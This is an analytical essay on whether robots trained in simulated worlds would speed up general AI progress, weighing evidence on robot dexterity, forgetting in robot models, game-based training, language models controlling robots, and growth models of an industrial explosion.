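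Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, raised a different objection in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). A human hand has about 17,000 receptors sensitive to light touch, and people use them constantly to adjust their grip. Video doesn't record what these receptors sense, so Brooks expects that training humanoids on video alone will not give them human-like dexterity, however much footage companies collect. The same argument applies to scenes made from photos.

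One reply is that people's movements already reflect what they feel. Someone wearing a recording device slows down when a lid sticks, and a model can learn from that change in motion. Generalist thinks teleoperated demonstrations are slower and less fluid partly because they lack touch feedback. The company lists "other sensor" inputs besides video but doesn't say whether they include touch, so GEN-1 is not a clear test of Brooks's claim. Still, GEN-1's box folding suggests that robots can do more without human-like hands than one might expect from his objection.

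Results with humanlike hands fit Brooks's view better. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists Google DeepMind's own scores for a humanoid called Apollo. With multi-fingered hands, it unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in 36% of the time. It scored 44% at tying a rubbish bag and 40% on a ziplock task. Screwing in a bulb requires lining up a thread that the hand partly hides, so touch would plausibly help, but the scores don't show why the robot failed. The 3D World Simulator's plug-and-socket test is more direct evidence that touch helps.

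### Robots at work

Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. In a proof of concept, a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Gemini Robotics 2 running on the Apollo robot had picked up objects from a table 68.4% of the time, so the higher figure probably reflects a well-chosen task as well as a better model. Describing an earlier stage of the company's humanoid work, Mercedes-Benz's production chief, Jörg Burzer, told WardsAuto that it was looking for repetitive and hazardous tasks for robots and training them away from the workforce. That training could have used real parts, a simulated line or both, and the 96% success rate doesn't show which. It also doesn't show how many attempts were made or how often humans intervened.

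Skild AI used simulation more explicitly, training its S1 model with NVIDIA's Isaac Lab simulator and Cosmos world models, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Skild AI utilise l'IA physique de NVIDIA pour apprendre de nouvelles tâches* (2026). Given one video of an unfamiliar task, S1 completed 66% of the individual steps, compared with 9% for a system that Skild did not name. At that rate, S1 would finish a five-step task about one time in eight, if steps succeed independently and the robot can't recover from a failure.

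Skild and NVIDIA also run two-armed robots at Foxconn, where one fits a metal power connector and drives 16 screws while assembling NVIDIA computer systems. The 66% came from Skild's internal tests, so it doesn't measure reliability at Foxconn. The published figures also don't separate the effect of simulated practice from the effects of real data and the model's design.

World Labs has the clearest commercial evidence that robots can be trained mainly in simulation. In July 2026 it acquired SceniX, a company that reconstructs real robot tasks as simulations. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes policies that were trained entirely in these simulations and then ran on several types of real robot. Five of the policies, including one that routes a power cord around a refrigerator and one that moves test tubes, each worked for an hour without human help. The power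 cord task is notable because SimFoundry and RoboSnap leave out cables.

The policies had no real training data, so their skills must have come from simulation. The results can't show whether simulation worked better than a few hours of teleoperation would have. World Labs gives no success rates, number of attempts or comparison policies for the one-hour runs, and it doesn't report how much work each reconstruction took.

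Niantic Spatial (2026) and the robotics company Flexion trained a humanoid robot to walk through an office using a simulation made from a few minutes of 360-degree video. In simulation, the camera-based policy reached its goal 97.8% of the time in one office and 75.0% in another. It did slightly better than a policy that used depth images, but it was tested in the reconstruction where it had trained, while the depth policy had trained elsewhere. The companies also showed the robot walking through the real office and avoiding a glass barrier, but they gave no success rate for these physical tests.

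Self-driving car companies have used simulation commercially for longer. In February 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, introduced a world model, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates camera and laser-scanner data for rare events such as a tornado near the road. World Labs cites driving as a precedent and says some of the most successful self-driving cars learned from both real and simulated driving, but it names no company and gives no figures. Driving is an imperfect precedent for household robots because a car is supposed to avoid touching other objects, while a robot arm has to touch them constantly.

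### Separating simulation from everything else

A high success rate at a factory is poor evidence for any particular training method. GEN-1 reached 99% on its chosen tasks without a large simulation dataset, so a competitor that reaches 96% with one may have done as well without it. Companies seldom announce failed pilots, and they tend to change the model, the data and the robot at the same time. Engineers at the site can also raise the success rate by controlling the lighting or presenting every part at the same angle.

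A fair test would train two copies of a policy on the same real data, add simulated practice to only one, and tune both equally well. The factory would then randomly assign attempts to the two policies, using the same robots during the same shifts. Detecting an improvement in success rate from 93% to 96% would take about 900 attempts with each policy. At one part a minute, a single robot could finish all 1,800 attempts in 30 hours.

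## Whether robot training improves AI's general abilities

Apart from any progress that comes from robots' physical work, training robots in simulation speeds up general AI only if learning to act improves abilities unrelated to robots. Several prominent researchers give reasons to expect that it does, but their arguments imply different predictions, so the same evidence can support one argument and count against another.

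### Bodies, world models and experience

One argument is that intelligence needs a body. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who doubts that video can teach dexterity, proposed in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that an intelligent system must ground its representations in the physical world. On this view, a model trained on text learns the word "mug" mainly through its relations to other words, while a robot can also learn which movements lift a mug and which spill the coffee. The strong form of the argument is that models without bodies will stall well short of human ability, even in abstract subjects.

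A narrower argument is that AI cannot predict the physical world but could learn to do so from video, without a body. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) quotes two supporters. Fei-Fei Li, who founded World Labs, says language models learn the statistical structure of text, while world models learn that of space and time. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, describes a world model as something that enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions".

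If this argument is right, text-trained models will keep failing at tasks that depend on how objects move and touch, and models trained to predict physical events will overtake them there. The claim that such training would also help with algebra goes further. World Labs trained its Atlas model from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data, but it lists only visual uses for Atlas, which don't test that claim.

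Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI will outgrow human data. A model that copies people has trouble going beyond what people know, whereas a system that acts and observes the results can keep producing new data. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. If they are right, progress should be rapid wherever a system can try things and get reliable feedback, whether or not the task is physical.

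### The advances of 2026 in mathematics and coding

General models made large advances in abstract subjects in 2026. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Scott Aaronson discussed the proof in *The Mathocalypse*. On the forum LessWrong, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the six months to early December, during a wave of AI results. In software, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

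Developers did not build these models around robot data, so the results are strong evidence against the claim that abstract reasoning needs a body. A defender of the claim could plausibly reply that text and pictures already contain much of what people learned through their own bodies. But models could then get that benefit without robot training, which weakens the practical case for it.

The same results fit Silver and Sutton's argument, since a proof checker gives the kind of feedback they describe. But the results have little bearing on whether text-trained models can handle physical tasks. Martin Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that chatbots can't pick up a coffee mug.

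The results also do not show that robot data would be useless. A model that does well without such data might do even better with it, and experiments are needed to find out.

### What robot training does to language and vision

A vision-language-action model usually begins as a vision-language model, so researchers can test it before and after it learns to control a robot. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) compares PaliGemma, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, with two robot models derived from it, π0-FAST and π0.5. PaliGemma answered 53.8% of questions about everyday photos correctly, while π0-FAST answered 9.9% and π0.5 answered 8.2%.

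Training on robot recordings changes a network's weights in ways that can damage what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Mixing language tasks into the robot training should help, but π0.5's training included them and forgetting still occurred.

Aissi and colleagues then tried to recover the lost abilities without retraining either model. They subtracted PaliGemma's weights from the robot model's and broke each layer's difference into components. The merged layer is θ = θ₀ + Σ αₖσₖuₖvₖᵀ, where θ₀ is PaliGemma's layer, each σₖuₖvₖᵀ is one component of the change, and αₖ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Setting every αₖ to 0 gives PaliGemma, and setting every αₖ to 1 gives the robot model. They adjusted only these fractions, aiming for a model that describes scenes like PaliGemma and moves like π0.5.

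| Test | PaliGemma | π0.5 | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about everyday photos | 53.8% | 8.2% | 48.7% |
| Robot scenes: state of an object | 44.4% | 8.8% | 32.3% |
| Robot scenes: spatial relations | 21.7% | 0% | 17.3% |
| Robot scenes: attributes of an object | 32.4% | 0% | 19.5% |
| Simulated robot tasks (average of three sets) | 0% | 91% | 90% |

The merged model kept π0.5's robot skill and recovered most of PaliGemma's ability to answer questions about photos, so most of the damage was avoidable. But the team had to choose the components carefully. A simple average of the weights of PaliGemma and π0-FAST failed every robot task.

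However, the merged model scored below PaliGemma on all four kinds of question, including questions about robot scenes, where robot training should help most. The team had tuned the merged model to imitate PaliGemma's descriptions, so it was unlikely to surpass PaliGemma. Still, the scores give no evidence that robot training helped the model answer questions.

*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports an even sharper drop in Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with four billion parameters. Its score on POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after training on robot recordings alone. Random answers would score about 50%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, and the score may exaggerate how much it forgot about objects. Training it on equal amounts of robot data and picture questions did not prevent the loss.

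Other training methods do much less damage. *Actions as Language* (2025) describes robot movements in ordinary language, so that the robot data resemble what the model has already learned. The model then needs only low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In tests that included questions about images and more than 800 trials on real robots, the model kept its core abilities and could follow instructions in several languages.

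*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) also reports that Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 remained strong on general tests, including graduate-level science and coding. But this model reasons about physical scenes and makes plans, while a separate vision-language-action model moves the robot. The result shows that a model can specialise in physical reasoning without losing its general abilities, but not what happens when a model learns motor commands. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a successor to ER 1.5, which is also a reasoning model, for understanding video and coordinating robots.

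Robots also perform worse when their models forget general vision and language skills. *MAPS* (2025) reviews studies that trace robot models' poor results in new settings largely to this forgetting. In one case, the part of the network that processes images lost much of its ability to judge depth. Other models focused on irrelevant parts of the image or failed when someone reworded an instruction. This suggests that general vision and language skills help robots act.

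### Practice in simulated worlds and games

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 is a closer test of whether a large general model can learn to act without losing its other skills. The team trained Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of its general model, to play video games from the screen image, using a virtual keyboard and mouse. Most of the data were recordings of people playing. The team added examples in which a larger Gemini model wrote reasoning and dialogue to accompany the actions, then trained the model further with reinforcement learning.

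SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate at game tasks and came close to human players. It also did better in games absent from its training. But as *SIMA 2* (2025) reports, its scores on unrelated tests fell:

| Test | Change after copying gameplay | Change after reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Graduate-level science | −16.3% | −19.5% |

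These are changes relative to the original model's score, so a 19.5% drop would take a science score of 60 to about 48. The paper calls the losses minor, but those in mathematics and science seem larger than that. The losses are still far smaller than those in the robot models, perhaps because the training included written reasoning. The apparent recovery in mathematics could be due to chance, since each competition exam has only 15 problems.

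There is better evidence that games can help. *Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL, a seven-billion-parameter model, on two simple games. One was Snake, in which a snake collects apples on a grid while avoiding collisions. In the other, the model judged whether an object had been rotated by 90 or 180 degrees. The training data contained no mathematics problems, but the model's average score rose from 47.7% to 50.6% on mathematics tests and from 44.8% to 57.1% on geometry. Its general vision scores hardly changed.

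The team then varied the Snake training to find out what mattered. The "block scenes" below are arithmetic questions about pictures of coloured blocks.

| Training | Mathematics | Geometry | Block scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 44.8% | 54.9% |
| Snake, full method | 49.4% | 55.0% | 82.6% |
| Snake described only in text | 48.5% | 50.3% | 80.1% |
| No written advice on how to reason | 48.0% | 50.1% | 80.4% |
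| Rewards for matching random moves | 47.5% | 47.5% | 55.4% |
| Copying the right moves | 38.0% | 32.1% | 71.5% |

The gains depend on correct rewards, so further training alone does not explain them. Seeing or moving through a world contributed little, since the text version, which gave the model only coordinates, produced about four-fifths of the average gain. Nearly all of the mathematics gain disappeared without advice such as counting grid steps to find the nearest apple. The largest gain was on block scenes, but another group's model, trained from the same starting point on mathematics problems, reached 79.3% on those scenes.

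Each training example was a single position in which the model had to choose the best and worst next moves. This is closer to solving a puzzle with a checkable answer than to controlling a body through hundreds of steps. The study therefore supports Silver and Sutton's argument more than the argument that intelligence needs a body. Similarly, *Game-RL* (2025) found that training the same model on 5,000 questions about games improved its general visual reasoning more than training it on 8,000 geometry and function problems.

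The last row of the table is the most relevant to robotics, because most large robot models learn mainly by copying demonstrations. Copying correct moves made the model worse at mathematics and geometry, although the game data were the same. If the pattern holds for robot models, reinforcement learning in simulation would be a better way to look for general benefits than recording more demonstrations. But nobody has shown that it holds for robot control, and SIMA 2's science score fell further after reinforcement learning.

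### General models that control robots

Brooks has also said that language has nothing to do with the hard problems of robotics (quoted in *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*). For years the evidence supported this view. In 2022 Google's SayCan system used a language model to work out that cleaning up a spill requires a rag, but other software had to move the arm. *SIMA 2* reports that an ordinary Gemini Pro model completed only 7% of the game tasks, and concludes that pretraining on language and images does not by itself produce competent action.

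That conclusion now looks too strong. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra, a general model that OpenAI released in September 2026, could itself specify the exact positions of a robot's gripper. Astra briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of π0.5 and other specialised models.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a broader test from November 2026. Language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model practised five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then made ten scored attempts, each with a new room, lighting and layout.

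| Model | Successes in 100 attempts | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, doing a sum on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. In every attempt, every model walked to a goal without knocking a package out of place. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, so it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

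Tests on real robots show similar progress. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes trials by the robotics company XDOF, in which general models controlled two-armed robots in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, an improvement too large to be explained by chance. The newer model could also spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

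A model's performance on a robot depends heavily on how the two are connected. In Anthropic's tests, models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints directly, but they could complete real tasks when they supervised a previously trained controller. Results from tests that use different control methods are therefore hard to compare.

Speed and cost are still serious limits. According to Williams, GPT-6 Astra paused for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, which is too slow for most robot work. Some researchers Williams interviewed think one large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Others expect robots to keep a small local model, because a large one reacts too slowly and the internet connection can fail. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on AI agents that operate robots, also lists delay and reliability as current limits but says developers can probably overcome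 them.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best general model finished one in ten of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in computing.

Playground, which runs an index of robot-control benchmarks, also looked at whether better coders make better robot controllers. Across 21 language models, the rank correlation between coding and robot scores was 0.81. This would be expected if general skill transfers to robots, since these models control a robot by writing code. But the newest leading models did better with robots than their coding scores predicted. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 382 points above the trend, which on Playground's scale means its odds of outscoring a given rival were about nine times what the trend predicted. Adjusting for a measure of general intelligence reduced the gap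 only slightly, to 362 points.

Playground suggests that the companies have started training their models specifically for robot use. If so, part of GPT-6.2 Astra's success comes from robot training rather than general ability. Robot training is a weaker explanation for the correlation among the older models, although newer models tend to be better at everything.

### Agentic RSR

General models can also help robots by building the simulation and writing the control program. *Agentic RSR* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used coding agents for both, on 18 tasks with two types of robot arm. Each simulation started from a video filmed while slowly circling the workspace. The robot was in every frame, so the software could find the scene's true size by matching the robot to an exact 3D model of it.

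An agent running Claude Opus 5.5 then edited each scene in the 3D modelling program Blender, for up to five rounds. After each round, a separate program compared the scene with the video from four viewpoints. It accepted the scene if the average depth error was below 15 cm and the colours and coverage were good enough. All 18 scenes passed with Opus 5.5, after 2.2 rounds on average, compared with 15 with GPT-6 Astra and only four with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The quality of the general model therefore made a large difference.

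The test was lenient about depth, though. An average error of several centimetres over the whole view is a poor measure of whether a drawer handle is in the right place. The true distances were also unknown, so the program compared the scene's depths with estimates from the same video.

GPT-6 Astra wrote the robot's program in three stages. At first it could read the objects' exact positions from the simulator. Then it had to rely on camera images, and finally it also had to handle random changes to the object positions, the camera and the arm's movements. The team transferred the finished program and the agent's notes on what had worked to the real robot, where the agent could look again, retry a step or change its approach.

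The system completed 10 of the 18 tasks in simulation and 8 of those 10 on the real robot. The paper's abstract emphasises that 80% of the simulated successes carried over, but the real robot completed 44% of all the tasks. Instruct2Act, an earlier method in which a language model writes robot programs, completed 5 of the 18 tasks in the real world. With so few tasks, the difference could easily be due to chance.

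More importantly, no one had to train a new robot policy. Two general models and some existing vision software turned a video into a working robot program for eight tasks. As general models improve, the same approach should produce better scenes and programs, which makes the first claim in the case for faster AI more plausible. But here again, general AI is helping robotics rather than the other way around.

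### The missing comparison

The evidence that general ability helps robots is clearly stronger than the evidence that robot training improves general ability. General models now control robots reasonably well in simulated and real tests, and robot models handle new situations worse when they lose general skills. Training on robot or game recordings lowered general scores in most of the experiments, and the best methods preserved them. The improvements in general scores came from training on small games with checkable answers.

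However, no one has run a fully controlled test of whether general skill transfers to robots or whether robot training improves general skill. For example, if OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra on robot data, its robot scores are weaker evidence that general skill transfers to robots. The robot data might also have contributed to its better coding scores, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

A good experiment would start with several identical copies of a general model and give each the same amount of extra training, but on different material.

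| Extra training | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| More text, code and pictures | How much any extra training helps |
| Video without actions | Whether predicting the physical world adds something |
| Practice with a simulated robot | Whether acting adds something beyond watching |
| Problems with checkable answers, such as proofs | Whether feedback works as well without a body |

Researchers would then test every copy on robot tasks and on unfamiliar problems in mathematics, coding and science. They should repeat the experiment with models of different sizes, because the severe forgetting reported so far was in models with three or four billion parameters, and larger ones may have more room for new skills. Reliably detecting an improvement from 50% to 52% would take nearly 10,000 questions per model if each model answers a separate set, and somewhat fewer if all the models answer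 the same ones.

For simulated robots to speed up general AI progress, an hour of computing used to train a model on them would have to improve it more than an hour used on the best alternative. Improving on the original model would not be enough. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that even training on Snake described in text is a strong alternative.

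## Models and forecasts of how much AI progress would speed up

Robots could speed up AI progress by doing physical work that AI companies depend on, even without improving any model's abilities. Published estimates of the effect differ enormously, largely because of different assumptions about how much of that work robots can take over. Most also take capable robots as their starting point. Simulations made from photos could help produce such robots sooner, but they wouldn't change the estimated effect once the robots exist.

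### Four routes from better robots to faster AI

| Route | Bottleneck it would relieve | Bottleneck it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Building chip factories, power plants and data centres | Shortage of construction and factory workers | Permits, grid connections, specialised machinery |
| Running laboratory experiments | Hours of skilled bench work | Slow physical processes, choice of what to test |
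| Drawing investment | Money for research and computing | Supply of chips, power and researchers |
| Training general models on robot data | Lack of data about acting in the physical world | Computing power for training and testing |

The most direct way robots could speed up AI progress is by helping to build data centres. *The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, reports that hundreds of planned data centres would each draw more than 300 megawatts, and that developers often expect to finish them in two or three years. Utilities have never had to supply such large sites so quickly. The report lists supply chains, the workforce and regulation as sources of strain. Robots could ease the shortage of workers and might eventually make more of the equipment, but sites would still have to wait for permits and grid connections.

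Laboratory robots could test new chip materials or cooling fluids overnight, but a chip wafer still spends months going through hundreds of processing steps, and machines already do most of the handling in a modern chip plant. Most AI research experiments are training runs on computers, which require no physical handling.

Investors have already put a lot of money into robots. Activant Capital reports that the humanoid maker Figure was valued at $39 billion in May 2026, before it had any revenue. FANUC, which has installed more than a million industrial robots, was worth about $36 billion. Some of this money could pay for models and chips that are useful outside robotics. But robot companies compete with other AI companies for chips and researchers, and simulated practice takes a lot of computing, so the net effect on general AI could be negative while chips are scarce.

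The fourth route would need robot data to improve general models, and the experiments so far mostly show losses.

### What happens when robots do only part of the work

If robots took over tasks that account for a fifth of the time needed to add computing capacity, and did them five times faster, a twelve-month project would take about ten months. The overall speedup is 1/((1 − p) + p/s), where p is the share of the original time those tasks took and s is how many times faster they become. With p = 0.2 and s = 5, that is 1/(0.8 + 0.04), or about 1.19.

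This formula is known as Amdahl's law, and engineers first used it to work out how much a computer gains when only part of a program runs faster. The untouched part soon dominates:

| Share of the work robots do | Speed-up if they are five times faster | Speed-up if they take no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.57 | 10 |

Better robots would therefore help more by taking on new kinds of work than by working faster. The evidence on simulation is weakest for new kinds of work, since reconstructed scenes have mainly helped robots do known tasks in known places.

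The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another. If a data centre takes 18 months to build and its grid connection takes 24 months, and both start at the same time, robots that halve the building time would not let it open any sooner. But cheap robot labour could let a company build at more sites at once, which would add capacity faster even if each site took as long as before.

A given percentage increase in computing capacity also produces a smaller percentage increase in the speed of AI progress. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour and C is the computing power available for research. With the same labour and 19% more research computing, software progress would be about 8% faster (1.19^0.45 ≈ 1.08). Even that overstates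 the early effect of robots. If they made building 19% faster, total capacity would at first be less than 19% higher, because the faster pace would add only new chips and wouldn't increase the number already installed.

### Software as the main source of progress

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Algorithmic progress means finding better ways to build and train models, which get more capability from the same chips. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the strongest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

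Kaplan can see Anthropic's training records, whereas outsiders have to estimate how much computing power each model used. Kaplan says the public estimates have typically been too high. If so, outsiders may have attributed too much of the recent gains to computing power and too little to software.

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* relies on such estimates and finds that reaching a given capability takes about six times less training computing each year. At that rate, better software provides the equivalent of 19% more training computing in about five weeks. Other estimates vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a rate of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025, compared with an older estimate of about three times a year for initial training between 2012 and 2023. The higher figures include later stages of training and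 measure how much less computing developers need to match an existing level of ability, which is easier than reaching a new one. At rates from three to 60 times a year, software would match the 19% gain in between two weeks and two months.

Chips still matter, since researchers use them to find better algorithms. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli points out that if AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power to test their extra ideas.

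Tadepalli was responding to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli calculated that AI's share falls below half when the growth in research computing is counted. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

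Either way, the acceleration came from AI that works on computers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is capabilities progressing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A new data centre typically takes longer than that to build, so on this timeline robots would arrive too late to make much difference.

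The case that robots would speed up AI progress is stronger if a lack of computing power limits software progress. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip designs or chip production. Robots would contribute mainly to chip production, which has the longest delays because it requires new factories.

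Researchers disagree about how soon software progress would need those factories. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, forecast the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. Their model assumes that algorithmic progress depends on investment in computing, which rules out runaway progress from software alone. Any slowdown in building chips and data centres would then slow AI progress through both smaller training runs and fewer new algorithms, so robots that prevented the slowdown would be valuable.

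Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a narrower version of the problem. Some algorithms help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones, so researchers with a fixed supply of chips would miss part of their benefit. Davidson concludes that this would probably slow progress only slightly, but the conclusion depends on a guess about how AI companies measure their own progress.

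### Robots that build more robots

Amdahl's law assumes that there is a fixed share of the work that robots can't do. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) consider what would happen if that share fell to zero. Robots could then build factories that make more robots, and physical production would keep growing without more human workers.

Davidson and Hadshar expect this to happen in stages, starting with AI that directs human workers. The best manual workers produce perhaps two to six times as much as average ones, so good instructions could bring many people closer to that level. If companies were also better run and more people moved into manual jobs, they estimate that total physical output might rise about tenfold without robots or robot simulations. The tenfold figure is very uncertain. One reader doubted that the number of manual workers could even double quickly,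 arguing that many office workers would prefer unemployment benefits to factory work.

Fully automated factories come next. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. With current hardware but abundant AI labour, Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that it would double in around a year. They think growth would then speed up, because in many industries costs fall as total production grows. They think robots would become twice as easy to make after between one and five doublings of the stock, which would allow their number to grow twice as fast.

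If halving the cost takes three doublings of the number of robots, the first three doublings take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the three after that nine months. The number of robots has grown 8-fold after three years, 64-fold after four and a half, and 512-fold after five and a quarter. If this continued forever, the periods would add up to six years (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …), at which point the number of robots would be infinite. That point would come after two years if halving the cost took one doubling, and after ten years if it took five.

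Real growth would stop long before that, and much of the debate is about where it would stop. Davidson and Hadshar look to biology for an upper limit on speed. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. Some readers found this limit too cautious, because evolution need not have found the fastest possible design. Others thought the model predicted growth that was too fast. One objected that it ignored Amdahl's law and the rising price of energy and raw materials. Another calculated that, with today's panels, a solar-powered factory can copy itself only as fast as its panels collect the energy needed to make the next set.

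The learning effect is the weakest assumption. Davidson and Hadshar base it on other industries because, they acknowledge, there are no reliable figures for robots.

### A calculation from industrial data

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, tested the idea against US government statistics on what each industry buys from the others. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* (2026) assumes that robots and AI replace every worker but technology otherwise stays the same.

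The calculation finds the fastest rate at which an economy can reproduce itself. Let x be a list of each industry's yearly output. Part of that output, Ax, goes into making other goods, as steel goes into machines, and another part, Dx, replaces worn-out equipment. If nobody consumes anything, the rest can become new equipment and buildings. Growing at a rate g requires new capital worth gKx, where K is the capital each industry needs per dollar of output. So x = Ax + Dx + gKx, and the model finds the mix of industries that makes g as large as possible.

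Suppose an economy has one industry, and each dollar of yearly output needs a dollar of capital, uses 40 cents of materials and wears out 10 cents of equipment. That leaves 50 cents to invest, so the growth rate g is 0.5 a year and output doubles in about 1.4 years. Binder's version has 398 industries, plus one that makes robots and one that runs computers. It also accounts for construction delays and the higher cost of mining poorer ores.

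| | Plants run at emergency capacity | Plants run every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|
| All output reinvested | Doubles in 1.2 years | Doubles in 9 months |
| Some output consumed | Doubles in 2.2 years | Doubles in 1.2 years |

The price of a robot has little effect on Binder's estimate of the doubling time, because factories and power plants make up far more of the capital that has to be copied. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000. If robots and the computing that replaces workers both cost ten times as much, the doubling time rises from about 1.2 years to just over two, assuming factories run at today's rate and before allowing for delays.

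Binder's results partly answer the objection about raw materials. Poorer ores of copper, nickel and other metals would barely slow growth, but building enough capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the remaining oil reserves. The economy would therefore have to switch to other energy sources, which grow more slowly with current technology.

Today's economy also has the wrong mix of industries for rapid growth, with too many shops and offices and too few makers of machinery. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 2*, Binder calculates that, without anyone's consumption falling, machinery and metal production could double within months, but energy production would take at least two years and more plausibly four or five. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* also identifies energy as the tightest bottleneck with current technology. Robots would therefore relieve the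 shortage of power, one of the main things AI companies need, years after they had relieved other shortages.

The biggest open question for AI progress is how fast the supply of advanced chips could grow. Some readers argued that the machines needed to make the most advanced chips are very hard to produce in large numbers. Binder replied that chip-making is too small a part of the economy's capital to hold back overall growth, but had not investigated the matter in detail. Even if that is correct, the economy could double every year while the supply of advanced chips, which AI progress depends on, grew more slowly.

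Another objection, raised by one reader, is that it's unclear who would buy all the extra goods as long as people control the economy. AI companies could buy a lot of computing, and governments might build for military reasons, but neither would necessarily reinvest half of everything the economy produces.

Binder discussed the series in a podcast episode, Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). Someone who reposted the episode on a forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That seems right, because the model assumes the hardest part, that robots can already do every physical job. The calculation doesn't include generated simulation. If simulation brought such robots a year closer, the growth curve would start a year earlier and keep the same shape. If training on teleoperation or human video produced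 such robots first, simulation would have made no difference.

### How many robots factories could make

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) look at the years before robots can build each other. They assume that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, and estimate how many robots human-run factories could be making by the end of 2030.

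| Robot | Made in 2025 | Clearly achievable yearly output, end of 2030 | More ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

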